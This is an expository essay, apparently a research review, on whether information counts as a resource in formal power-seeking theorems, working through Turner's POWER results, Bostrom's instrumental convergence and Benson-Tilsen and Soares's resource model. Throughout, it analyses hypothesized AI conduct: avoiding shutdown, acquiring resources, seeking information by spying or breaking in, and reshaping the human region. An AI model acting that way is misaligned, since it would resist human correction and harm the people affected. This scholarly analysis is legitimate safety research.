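# Information as a resource in formal models of power-seeking and resource acquisition

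## What would it mean for information to be a resource?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, because those means are useful for most goals. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final one. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win yacht races could both use more money. AI researchers use the claim to make predictions. Even if nobody knows a future system's final goals, it may be possible to predict its instrumental ones. The usual candidates are survival, energy, money and computing power. Knowledge seems to belong on this list, since ignorance rarely makes a goal easier to achieve. However, the best-known mathematical results concern agents that already know the state of their world, and new information doesn't help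 such agents.

### Information on the informal lists

The argument goes back to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that systems with harmless-looking goals would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless explicitly counteracted. The standard example is a chess robot whose only goal is to win games. It would still resist being unplugged, because it couldn't win games if it were turned off.

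In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) said that nearly every system would want a careful model of itself, and that learning faster would benefit a system for the rest of its existence. But the resources he listed were physical: space, time, free energy and matter. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) added information, writing under the heading of resource acquisition that systems will want to get it "through trading, spying, breaking in, or through better sensors".

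The standard wording of the claim comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which argues that some things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. He puts information under cognitive enhancement because it improves decisions, but adds that an agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and that knowledge takes time, effort and storage. A footnote gives the example of the sea squirt, which digests part of its brain after its swimming larva finds a rock and attaches itself permanently.

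In another footnote, Bostrom ties information to resources more closely. He describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each test brings less benefit than the one before, but the agent keeps testing, and keeps acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action has higher expected utility. An agent that could observe its 32 paperclips with certainty would not have this reason to acquire resources. Uncertainty can therefore create a demand for ordinary resources, which a model without uncertainty leaves out.

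Bostrom's wording combines two claims that Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things would help with a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue those things. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, because Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. Similarly, reading everyone's mail might be useful for most goals and still be something most agents would not do. Theorems about instrumental convergence primarily concern Goal Realization. Their conclusions about behaviour depend on the assumption that an agent always takes whatever action scores best by its own goal, which may or may not be true of real systems.

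### Agents that see the whole state

These theorems are usually set in a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which an agent sees the current state, acts, and moves to a new state with known probabilities. *Partially observable MDPs* (2026), a set of MIT lecture slides, contains a useful example. A robot stands in a corridor that leads to a T-junction, with a reward of +100 in one arm and −100 in the other. The states are the squares of the corridor, the actions are steps from one square to the next, and every step succeeds.

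Three more terms complete the model.

- A *reward function* assigns a number to each state: here +100 and −100 for the two arms and 0 everywhere else. It stands for the agent's goal. Swapping the two big numbers gives a robot that wants the opposite arm.
- A *policy* is a rule that picks an action for every state, such as "walk to the junction, then turn left". An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats.
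- The *discount rate*, written γ, lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks rewards that come later. A reward *t* steps away counts for γ^*t* of its face value, so at γ = 0.9 the prize of 100, three steps off, counts for 72.9.

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) take an MDP without a specified reward function and work out which actions are optimal for most reward functions. They define a state's POWER as, roughly, the best value attainable from that state, averaged over many reward functions. The theorist doesn't know which goal the agent has, but the agent knows its goal and sees its state. In the corridor, it already knows which arm holds the reward, so a map on the wall would not help it.

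*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) uses decision trees and assigns utility to final outcomes rather than to rewards collected along the way. A tree branches at the agent's choices and at chance events, and each path ends in a final outcome. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice in the tree. Together, the strategy and the tree determine a *lottery*, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. A utility function scores each outcome, and a lottery's expected utility is the average score, weighted by probability. For example, a robot that turns left without knowing what it will find faces a lottery with equal chances of fortune and ruin. If those outcomes score 100 and −100, the lottery's expected utility is 0. Tarsney's agents choose the lottery with the highest expected utility among those they can reach.

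### Agents that have to find out

In the MIT version of the puzzle, the robot does not know which arm is which. The state now has two parts, the robot's position and the prize's location, and the robot sees only the first. A map elsewhere in the corridor shows with certainty where the prize is. An MDP in which the agent receives signals about the state instead of the state itself is called a partially observable MDP, or POMDP. It adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each, given the action just taken and the resulting state.

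A *belief state* is the set of probabilities an agent assigns to the possible hidden states, given what it has seen. The robot starts by assigning a probability of one half to each side. After reading the map, it assigns 1 to one side and 0 to the other. The belief state holds everything in the agent's history that bears on the future, so the agent can forget the history itself, and a policy for a POMDP can be a rule from belief states to actions ("when unsure, go and read the map"). A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are belief states.

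The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each hidden state's old probability by the chance that the state would have produced the observation, then rescales the results to sum to 1. The MIT slides illustrate this with a tiger that is equally likely to be behind either of two doors. Listening identifies the correct door 85% of the time. If the agent hears a roar on the left, the products are 0.5 × 0.85 for "left" and 0.5 × 0.15 for "right", which rescale to 0.85 and 0.15. A second roar on the left raises the probability of "left" to 0.97, while one on the right returns the agent to even odds.

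The slides also include a planning shortcut that assumes the whole state will become visible at the next step and picks the action with the best average value under that assumption. This removes the reason to seek information. In the corridor, a robot using the shortcut never goes to the map, because it always expects to know everything one step later, so it walks to the junction instead. If it can also stand still, it then stays there forever, because turning either way has an average value of 0, while the planner values waiting one step for the answer at nearly as much as the prize.

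### What a signal is worth

The value of information is the best expected utility with a signal minus the best expected utility without it. Write *o* for an observation, *a* for an action and *u* for utility. Then

value of information = Σₒ P(*o*) · maxₐ E[*u* | *a*, *o*] − maxₐ E[*u* | *a*]

In the first term, the agent picks the best action after seeing *o*, and the sum averages over the possible observations. In the second term, it has to pick one action for all of them.

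Suppose there are two equally likely hidden states and two actions, and each action yields a payoff of 1 in its matching state and 0 in the other. Without knowing the state, the agent has an expected payoff of ½ from either action. A signal that reveals the state lets the agent choose the matching action every time, for a payoff of 1, so the signal is worth 1 − ½ = ½. If the signal is right only 85% of the time, following it gives an expected payoff of 0.85, so it is worth 0.85 − 0.5 = 0.35. The gain comes from using a contingent strategy, a plan that specifies what to do after each possible observation, so an agent that would take the same action whatever it observed would gain nothing from the signal.

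Bostrom infers from the definition that the value of information is never negative (for free information this is Good's theorem) and is zero when the information will never affect a decision. The tiger problem illustrates the second case. At each move, the agent must either listen, which loses 1 point, or open a door, which gains 10 points if the door is safe and loses 100 if the tiger is behind it. With two moves, the agent can listen once and then open the door away from the roar, but opening it yields 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average, while listening again loses only 1. The agent therefore listens twice and ends at −2, the same score as a deaf agent, so its hearing is worth nothing. With three moves, it can wait for two matching roars, after which opening the other door gains about 6.7 points on average. The best plan now averages about 2.7 points overall, while a deaf agent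 still can't do better than avoid the doors and end at −3. The extra move therefore raises the value of hearing from zero to about 5.7 points.

Bostrom adds that the definition rests on idealisations that often fail in the real world. It leaves out any value that knowledge has for its own sake, and it assumes that other agents can't see into this one. The claim that information's value is never negative also requires that getting the signal carries no penalty, removes no option and changes nothing else in the world. Neither of the MIT examples meets that condition, because the agent listening for the tiger loses a point each time it listens, and the robot that goes to the map reaches its prize later, when the prize is worth less.

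Each of these figures applies to a single goal. If the two states and two actions stay the same but the agent's goal changes so that both actions yield a reward of 1 in both states, the signal that was worth ½ is worth 0. A claim about convergence has to hold across goals, so a high value of information for any one goal can't establish it.

### A key, a guide and something to sell

"Information is a resource" can mean at least three different things, and the formal models treat them very differently.

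Information can work like a key by making an action possible, as a password does. A standard MDP can represent this by including in the state whether the agent has the password, just as it would include whether the agent carries a metal key. States with the password give the agent options that states without it lack, so a theorem that favours states with more options applies to the password as it does to other resources.

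Information can also be a good that its holder sells or withholds. A secret may be worth a lot to an agent whose own decisions it doesn't affect, because someone else will pay for it or because a rival does worse without it. Omohundro's "trading" and "spying" suggest this kind of world, where other agents hold information. Economists of information make a matching distinction between value in use and exchange value, which *Assessing the Value of Peer-Produced Information for Exploratory Search* (2015), a study of social tagging, takes from earlier work by Repo. Information is an unusual commodity because the seller still has it after the sale and the buyer has trouble judging its worth before using it. Still, a model that includes a buyer can treat a stock of secrets much as it treats a stock of money.

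Information can also be a guide that shows the agent which of its available actions is best. The formula measures information in this sense, which is the hard one for the formal models to capture. The robot at the junction could already turn left or right before it read the map. Reading the map adds no squares to the corridor and no actions for the robot to take. It changes only the robot's belief, and an MDP can't represent a belief about the current state that differs from the truth. If a theorem compares states by the physical options they open, it therefore assigns the same value to the robot that has read the map and the robot that hasn't.

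Whether a piece of information is a key or a guide depends partly on how finely the model describes actions. Suppose a safe has a four-digit code. If the model has a single action, "open the safe", and only agents with the code can take it, the code is a key. If the model has 10,000 actions, one for each setting of the dial, every agent can take all of them, and the code is only a guide to which one to take. A modeller can therefore make some information count as an option by choosing coarse actions. That is legitimate for passwords, but it would prove very little about curiosity in general, because the modeller has decided beforehand which pieces of knowledge make new actions available.

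Tarsney, like Omohundro and Bostrom, lists information among the proposed convergent goals, and he thinks it clearly increases an agent's power to achieve its ends. For information as a guide, this claim still needs proof. To fully establish that most goals favour finding things out, the theorems about states and resources would have to show that, for most goals, an agent does better knowing more when everything else about its situation is the same, and that it would give up something to know more.

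## What do Turner's theorems prove, and where does knowledge drop out?

Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They describe an agent's options without mentioning its goal, then count the goals for which each set of options is best. This count does not depend on what the agent knows.

### Options without goals

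Turner's theorems start from a Markov decision process (MDP) without a reward function, which leaves only states, actions and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. In the running example, an agent stands at a crossroads with three exits. One leads to a dead end that the agent can never leave. The left exit leads through a hallway to rooms A and B, and the right exit leads through another hallway to rooms C and D. The agent can stay in A, but it can't stay in B and has to return to A. It can stay in either C or D, or move back and forth between them.

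A *visit distribution* gives the number of visits a policy makes to each state, with later visits discounted. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent starts in A. If it stays there, its discounted visits to A add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it alternates between the rooms, it makes about 5.26 discounted visits to A and 4.74 to B, which also add up to 10. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), so a policy can only change how the visits are divided among the states.

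To find a policy's value, multiply each state's reward by the number of discounted visits and add up the results. If A pays 0.2 and B pays 0.8, staying in A is worth 2 and alternating is worth about 4.84. The optimal value of a state is the best of these sums:

V\*(s) = max over f in F(s) of Σ f(s′) · R(s′)

Here F(s) is the set of visit distributions available from state s, and R is the reward function. F(s) depends only on the environment and R only on the goal, so a theorist can hold F(s) fixed and vary R.

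Some visit distributions are not the only optimal choice under any reward function. For example, alternating between rooms C and D is never strictly better than staying in whichever room gives more reward. Turner and colleagues call such distributions dominated and can mostly ignore them in their proofs.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues define POWER by averaging this optimal value over many reward functions, with two adjustments:

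POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ · E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The agent collects the reward of its current state, R(s), whatever it does next. POWER is meant to measure control over the future, so its definition subtracts this reward. The remaining discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ) − 1 = γ/(1 − γ), and the factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales them to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per visit, and it stays finite as γ approaches 1.

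Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. In the dead end, the agent gets the same reward *x* forever. Its optimal value is *x*/(1 − γ), which becomes *x*γ/(1 − γ) after the subtraction and *x* after the rescaling. The average of *x* is ½, so the dead end has a POWER of ½.

From C, the agent can stay there or move to D and stay there. From the next step on, it gets the larger of the two rewards, so the POWER of C is the expected maximum of two draws. The maximum is below *m* only if both draws are, which happens with probability *m*². The maximum therefore has density 2*m*, and its mean is the integral of 2*m*² from 0 to 1, which is ⅔.

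Room A falls in between. An agent that prefers B can be there only every other step, so the POWER of A is (⅔ + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9. Each additional room where the agent can stay raises POWER further, but by less than the one before. If the agent can stay in any of *n* rooms, and can step directly from one of them to all the others, that room has a POWER of *n*/(*n* + 1), or about 0.91 for ten rooms.

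### What counts as "most goals"

These numbers depend on the uniform distribution. If every reward function being averaged gives reward only in the dead end, the dead end has the highest POWER. A skeptic could therefore reject any claim about POWER by choosing a different distribution.

Turner and colleagues define "most" goals by comparing each goal with its own rearrangements. Permuting a reward function keeps the same rewards but changes which states get them. The function's orbit is the set of all versions that permutations can produce. An inequality holds for "most" goals if, in every orbit, at least as many versions strictly satisfy it as strictly violate it. The same definition covers distributions over reward functions, which also have orbits.

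If a reward function gives reward only at the dead end, its orbit also contains functions that give reward only at A, only at C, and so on. The skeptic's example still counts, but as one case among several.

The count is limited because it gives every permutation equal weight. As Turner and colleagues point out, AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some members of an orbit are more likely than others to end up in a real system. A result that holds for most of an orbit therefore may not be likely to hold in practice.

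Their theorems also rely on a formal sense in which one set of options is at least as rich as another. One set contains a *copy* of another if swapping some states' labels turns the second set into part of the first. From A, the agent can either stay or alternate with B. Swapping A with C and B with D turns these options into staying at C or alternating with D, both of which are available from C. From C, the agent can also move to D and stay there, which has no counterpart at A. The options at C therefore contain a copy of those at A, and C has at least as much POWER for most distributions (proposition 6.6).

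### The swapping argument

The proofs all rest on one counting trick, which is easiest to see with three outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player eats things in a maze and dies on touching a ghost. If Pac-Man goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Take a utility function with the values 10, 5 and 0. Its orbit has six members:

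| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best outcome | Best direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | ghost | left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | ghost | left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | cherry | right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | cherry | right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | apple | right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | apple | right |

If dying is strictly best under a utility function, swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry gives the cherry the highest utility, so going right becomes strictly best. This swap turns the first row into the third and the second into the fourth. Two different rows can't become the same row, because repeating the swap restores the original. Every goal that favors left therefore has its own partner that favors right, so the goals that favor left can't be in the majority.

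The argument doesn't work in reverse. Swapping ghost and cherry in the last row gives 5, 0 and 10, and the apple is still best. No single swap turns all four goals that favor going right into goals that favor going left.

A second swap, between ghost and apple, turns the first two rows into the last and the fifth. These rows differ from the ones the first swap produced, because the apple is now best instead of the cherry, so at least twice as many goals favor right as left. The argument also holds when values are tied. With the values 10, 10 and 0, the orbit has three members. Two make Pac-Man indifferent between left and right, and the third favors right.

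The 2021 paper does not settle whether more swaps guarantee a larger majority. Turner and Tadepalli prove that they do. If *n* permutations each turn every goal favoring the smaller set into one favoring the larger set, and never produce the same goal twice, the majority is at least *n* to 1. With a thousand fruits instead of two, at least a thousand times as many goals would favor staying alive as would favor dying.

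### The three results and their conditions

**Proposition 6.9** compares two actions available in the same state. Call them *a* and *a′*, and suppose the visit distributions that begin with *a* contain a copy of those that begin with *a′*. Two conclusions follow, each with a further condition:

- If the agent can never get back to the starting state after taking *a′*, then for most distributions *a* leads to at least as much POWER on average.
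- If the agent can reach the states that lie behind *a* and *a′* only by taking one of these actions in the starting state (or an action with identical effects), then for most goals *a* does at least as well as *a′* in the count of which action is optimal.

Both conclusions hold at every discount rate. At the crossroads, going right meets all the conditions when compared with going left. It also offers an undominated option with no counterpart on the left, so the reverse claims are false for every γ strictly between 0 and 1.

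The copy has to match step by step. If the right-hand hallway were one step longer, the agent would reach C and D later than it reaches A and B, and no relabelling could remove the difference in discounted visits. Turner and colleagues describe such symmetries as hard to satisfy.

**Theorem 6.13** avoids the timing problem by considering agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, which corresponds to γ = 1. Only the long-run share of time spent in each state then matters, so the length of a hallway is irrelevant. The theorem compares two sets of long-run outcomes, X and Y. It requires that X contain a copy of Y, and that the states involved in X and Y not appear in any other long-run outcome that could be strictly optimal. Under these conditions, for most goals, optimal policies end up in X at least as often as in Y.

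Without the second condition, swapping the rewards of states in X and Y could change the value of a third outcome that passes through the same states, and that outcome might then have a higher value than both.

**Corollary 6.14** applies the theorem to a single end state. Suppose an agent that maximizes average reward can reach at least two states with certainty and stay in any of them forever. For most goals, the agent does at least as well by ending up somewhere other than the first of these states as by ending up there. If there are three such states, it is false that ending up in the first is at least as good for most goals.

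The corollary is about where the agent stays. It implies that a robot tends not to stay forever at any given spot in a room, but not that it avoids passing through that spot. An agent can't leave shutdown, however, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter that state. Turner and colleagues conclude from this that agents maximizing average reward tend to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action more likely to be optimal leads to the state with less POWER. In a small environment, going north leads to a state with a POWER of ¾, and going northeast leads to one with a POWER of ⅔. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, going northeast is optimal with probability ⅔. A proof that knowledge raises POWER would therefore not settle whether most agents should seek knowledge.

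### Why a signal is worth nothing here

As in any MDP, the agent sees the true state and knows the transition probabilities, and here it also follows an optimal policy. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total reward from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. Now give the agent a signal *o* about the state it is in. It already assigns probability 1 to the true state, so the signal can't change its beliefs, and Q(s, a) stays the same for every action. The value of the signal is

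Σₒ P(o | s) · maxₐ Q(s, a) − maxₐ Q(s, a) = 0

because the probabilities P(o | s) sum to 1. This calculation makes no assumption about the reward function, so the value is zero for every goal in every orbit. Permuting rewards can't turn a worthless signal into a useful one.

Memory is useless to the agent for a similar reason. The proof of proposition 6.9 relies on the standard result that, in an MDP, a policy that depends on the past can't do better than the best policy that depends only on the current state.

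The model includes chance. A robot might slip on a wet floor and end up in the wrong room one time in ten, and it can't tell in advance whether it will slip. A warning would be valuable, but the model has no source for one. If there were a warning light, it would be part of the state and the robot would already see it, so when the robot acts, it has nothing left to find out about the risks it faces.

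A modeller can put knowledge back by adding it to the state. Suppose each of a robot's positions comes in two versions, one where it has read a map and one where it hasn't. Reading the map is an action the robot can't undo, and it can stand still. Before reading, it can do everything it could do afterwards, by leaving the map alone, and it can also read the map. Its options before reading therefore contain a copy of its options after reading, so by proposition 6.6 it has at least as much POWER before it reads the map as after, for most distributions.

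So this repair makes ignorance look like an advantage. Under the theorem, reading the map is an irreversible loss of options, like breaking a vase in Turner and colleagues' example. Some of the permuted reward functions give the robot reward for not having read the map, and it loses that reward by reading. Reading brings no offsetting gain, because the robot was going to turn the right way anyway. To count the gain, the model has to make the robot's actions depend on what it has observed, which requires histories or belief states.

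### Uncertainty about the goal

The average over reward functions reflects the theorist's uncertainty, not the agent's. Turner and colleagues describe the distribution as representing "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Thorstad restates the model in similar terms, with credences over reward functions that give each act some probability of being optimal. The theorems don't need this uncertainty, since someone who knows the exact reward function can still count its permutations.

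POWER takes the best value for each reward function before averaging, so the agent learns its goal before it chooses. In room C, this gives ⅔. An agent that had to commit to C or D before learning its goal would expect only ½ from either. The difference, ⅙, is the value of information about its own goal. The formula assumes the agent has this information, so the agent never has to do anything to get it.

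Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, also describes a game in which an AI doesn't know its objective until a human communicates it. Until then, the AI maximizes its expected performance over a range of plausible objectives. It has a reason to keep its options open because what it learns later will affect its choice. Here, the same average over reward functions describes the agent's own uncertainty about its objective.

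Uncertainty about the world could give agents with a single, known goal a similar reason to keep options open. A reader proposes this in a comment on Turner's blog post *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, comparing it to having money for unforeseen circumstances. The idea is plausible, but the 2021 proofs don't use it. They derive the value of options from differences between goals, in a world where only the outcomes of chance are unforeseen.

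### An agent that doesn't know its way around

Turner and colleagues come closer to treating knowledge as power in an appendix to the 2021 paper. They observe that there is a policy under which the reader picks a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say that the reader has the power to win. POWER measures how well an agent could do with the best policy that exists, whether or not the agent could find it.

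Their example has an astronomically large number of actions. At the start, half of them lead left and half lead right. On the left, half of the actions lead to one end state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third end state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the right side has a POWER of ¾, the expected maximum of three draws, and the left side has ⅔. But an agent that learns by trying actions at random will almost certainly never find the two special actions. For that agent, going right leads to a single end state, worth ½ on average, so the left side is better.

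To capture this, Turner and colleagues replace the optimal policy with the best one the agent knows about. An agent that knows nothing about the environment acts randomly and scores ½. It scores ¾ once it knows how to reach the three easy end states, and ⅚, the expected maximum of five draws, once it has full knowledge. The available actions are the same throughout, so each gain comes from information used as a guide.

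This is the closest the paper comes to showing that information is a resource, but it is a definition with an example, not a theorem about most goals. The modeller supplies the agent's policies, so the model doesn't include exploration as an action or what the agent would give up to explore. The agent also still sees which state it is in and is ignorant only of what its actions do.

### What the authors expect

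*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* acknowledges that most real-world tasks are partially observable, and Turner's blog post explaining the theorems, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, lists full observability as an assumption. In Pac-Man, for instance, the state is the whole game screen. Turner had already extended the earliest theorems to environments that involve chance and to those where the next state depends on several earlier ones. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* marks which of its listed assumptions have been relaxed, and "finite and fully observable" is not one of them.

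Turner and colleagues leave partial observability to future work, but write that they "expect the key conclusions to generalize". They also leave irregular stochasticity, where the probabilities don't match from one option to another. Suppose one action leads to two rooms with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while a second action leads to two other rooms with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2. Relabelling the rooms can't turn 0.9 into 0.8, so neither action is a copy of the other. Noisy observations can easily produce mismatched probabilities, so partial observability and irregular stochasticity are likely to arise together.

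Their expectation is reasonable for the conclusions they have in mind about staying alive and keeping options open, since an agent that can't see its whole environment still can't do much after shutdown. But proving it would only show that agents with a partial view also favor keeping options open. Whether most of them would give something up to see more is a separate claim, which can't be stated in the model behind the 2021 theorems because every signal in that model is worth zero.

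## Can information be a resource in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model?

Turner's theorems have no separate category for resources, so money and energy matter only because they lead to states with more options. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) instead models resources explicitly, as items that an agent can collect, spend and move around. A modeller can include some kinds of information among these items, and the paper's theorems then apply to that information. But the model has no place for information that shows the agent what to do, because the agent already knows the best plan.

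Most power-seeking theorems build on Turner's model, as Thorstad notes, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorem is older and independent of it. Soares directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Benson-Tilsen was an associate there. According to MIRI's announcement, *New paper*, the aim was to make Omohundro's and Bostrom's arguments more precise and test them in simple settings.

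### Regions and resources

The model's universe consists of *n* regions, each in some state. At every time step, the agent chooses an action for each region. That action and the region's current state fully determine its next state, so there is no randomness and no region directly changes the state of another.

Regions affect each other only through resources. At each step, the agent divides some or all of its resources among the regions, giving each resource to at most one region. A region's share determines which actions the agent can take there. Each region then returns a set of resources, which may be smaller or larger than its share or contain different resources. The agent then holds the resources it didn't allocate plus those the regions returned.

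A strategy is a complete list of actions and allocations from the first step to the last. It is feasible if the agent always has the resources that its next actions need. The agent's utility adds up over regions and depends only on their final states:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

The agent follows whichever feasible strategy gives the highest U.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares divide the universe into regions so that they can describe an agent that doesn't care about some part of the world for its own sake. They are addressing the objection that a powerful AI would leave humans alone if it had no interest in them. An agent is *indifferent* to region *i* if Uᵢ is the same for all of the region's states, so anything it does there is purely instrumental.

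### Cheap lunches and three theorems

An action is *null* if it returns no resources beyond those the agent put in. A null action may still change its own region, but it can't help the agent anywhere else.

A *cheap lunch* is a plan for a single region in which every action returns at least what the agent put in, and at least one action returns something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of building solar panels, which takes energy at first, but the panels later collect more energy than they took to build. A *free lunch* is a cheap lunch that needs no resources to start.

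The theorems concern an agent that could have a cheap lunch in region *i*:

- Theorem 1: Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *i*, and some optimal strategy leaves enough resources free for the cheap lunch. Then there is an optimal strategy with a non-null action in region *i*.
- Theorem 2: Let *u* be the best utility that the agent can get outside region *i* without any resources from it. Suppose the cheap lunch would supply the resources for a strategy *b* in the other regions, the two plans don't compete for resources, and U(*b*) > *u*. If the agent is indifferent to region *i*, every optimal strategy has a non-null action there.
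- Theorem 3: Suppose the agent does care about region *i*, but its best and worst states differ by at most Δ in utility. The conclusion of theorem 2 still holds if U(*b*) > *u* + Δ.

The proof of theorem 2 compares two kinds of strategy, one of which combines the cheap lunch with *b*. Because the agent is indifferent to region *i*, the region contributes a constant *k* whatever happens there, so the combined strategy has utility U(*b*) + *k*.

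If a strategy has only null actions in region *i*, the agent never gets anything new from the region, so it could have kept whatever it sent there and done the same things elsewhere. Its utility outside the region is therefore at most *u*. Its total utility is at most *u* + *k*, which is less than U(*b*) + *k*, so no such strategy is optimal.

Unlike Turner and colleagues, Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't count goals. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if one exists, theorem 1 covers every goal that is indifferent to the region. Theorem 2 is stronger but requires U(*b*) > *u*, a condition that depends on the goal.

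### The Bit Universe

To illustrate the theorems, Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe a universe in which every region contains *m* bits. Each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. At each step, in each region, the agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which yields one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0. The agent wants as many 1s as possible, and it weights the 1s in region *i* by wᵢ ≥ 0.

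Suppose the agent is indifferent to region *h*, cares about every other region, starts without energy, and faces at least *m* zeros outside *h*. Then every optimal strategy burns all, or all but one, of the bits in *h*.

To see why, suppose two bits in *h* are left unburned at the end. The agent could then have done better. If a 0 remains elsewhere, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains, the agent must have burned some bit outside *h*, because *h* has supplied at most *m* − 2 units of energy, too few to flip *m* zeros. It could have burned one of the two bits in *h* instead, and used the energy from the other to make sure the bit it spared is a 1.

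An agent that does care about *h* will also alter it. If two bits there are still 0, the agent can burn one and use the energy to turn the other into a 1, so an optimal strategy leaves at most one 0. Benson-Tilsen and Soares take *h* to be where humans live and conclude that such an agent would be unlikely to satisfy human preferences, whatever weight it gives the region.

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, objects that the weights come from outside the model, presumably from the agent's designers, who could make *w*ₕ large. The agent would then tend to move resources into the human region. This is a fair objection to reading the Bit Universe as a forecast, although an agent that fills a region with 1s still isn't giving its inhabitants what they want. Tarsney objects more generally that results with such specific rules for regions and resources offer only limited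 support for a claim about a wide range of situations. For information, the most important rule is that the agent follows the best feasible strategy.

### A password in the resource set

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intend the resource set to be broad. They write that it is "not restricted in any way to represent only concrete resources". Their main example is technology. A technique for turning ore into metal can be an element of the set, and an agent can smelt only if it allocates both the ore and the technique. Smelting returns the metal in place of the ore. They treat space travel similarly. The agent has only ineffective actions in distant regions until it obtains and spends the resources that represent the means of getting there.

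A password can also be a resource in this model. Suppose one region contains a safe, worth 1 to the agent if open and 0 if shut, and the action "open" requires the element *password*. A second region, to which the agent is indifferent, contains a note. Reading the note requires no resources and returns *password*, so it is a free lunch. Without anything from the second region, the agent can get at most *u* = 0, but with the password it can get *u* = 1. By theorem 2, every optimal strategy therefore takes a non-null action in the region with the note.

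The theorem identifies a region but doesn't specify which resource in it an optimal strategy uses. If a crowbar lay next to the note, an optimal strategy could involve taking the crowbar instead of reading the password. But if the note is the only source of anything new, every optimal strategy includes reading it.

The model can also represent a secret that the agent can sell. The buyer is part of a region, and the action "sell" requires the secret and returns both the secret and some money, so selling it is a cheap lunch.

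### Why guidance doesn't fit

The agent knows the starting state and can predict the definite result of every action, so it can work out in advance everything it will observe. A plan that responds to observations can't do better than a fixed list of actions, because the agent could have written the right responses into the list from the start. As in Turner's model, a signal is therefore worth nothing to the agent, whatever its goal.

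Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that a system can maximize expected utility, which they acknowledge is "tantamount to assuming that the system is more or less omniscient".

If the model has a separate action for every setting of the safe's dial, the password identifies which available action opens the safe but doesn't make any new action available. Theorem 2 then no longer implies that the agent must read the note.

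| Actions in the model | Best utility without the note | Best utility with the note | Must the agent read the note? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Open", which requires the password | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 dial settings, which require nothing | 1 | 1 | No |

In the version with 10,000 settings, one feasible strategy is to dial the right code immediately, and the agent picks it. The inequality U(*b*) > *u* then becomes 1 > 1, which is false.

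Moore (1980), in *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, argues that the "Open" version gets the role of knowledge wrong. Moore was writing about early planning programs, almost all of which assumed complete knowledge of the problem. Such a program could list "knows the combination" as a precondition for dialling it. In Moore's view, a person needs that knowledge to identify which action is dialling the combination, not to perform the action, since anyone can physically turn the dial. Similarly, phoning someone requires knowing the number, and pushing a block to a place requires knowing where the place is. Writing a separate precondition for each case obscures what they have in common.

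Moore uses litmus paper to illustrate another problem. The paper turns red or blue, and someone who knows how it works can infer whether a solution is acid. If a program lists "knows whether the solution is acid" as an effect of dipping the paper, the programmer has made the inference for the agent. Elements of Benson-Tilsen and Soares's resource set have the same limitation. The modeller chooses which actions each element makes available, and no rule in the model ties the element to a fact about the world.

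Treating knowledge as a required item also means that an agent without it can never succeed by guessing. Suppose a lock has two settings and the agent doesn't know which one opens it. A real agent can guess and will succeed half the time, so knowing the right setting raises its chance of success from one half to one. If the model requires that knowledge, the chance rises from zero to one, which makes the knowledge look twice as valuable as it is.

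### One fact in many places

Disjoint allocation causes a smaller difficulty. The agent can send each resource to only one region, which makes sense for energy because a unit of it can't power two machines at once, but the same fact can be used in many places. Jones and Tonetti (2020), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, call data nonrival because many firms can use the same medical records or driving data simultaneously, and they note that this leads to increasing returns.

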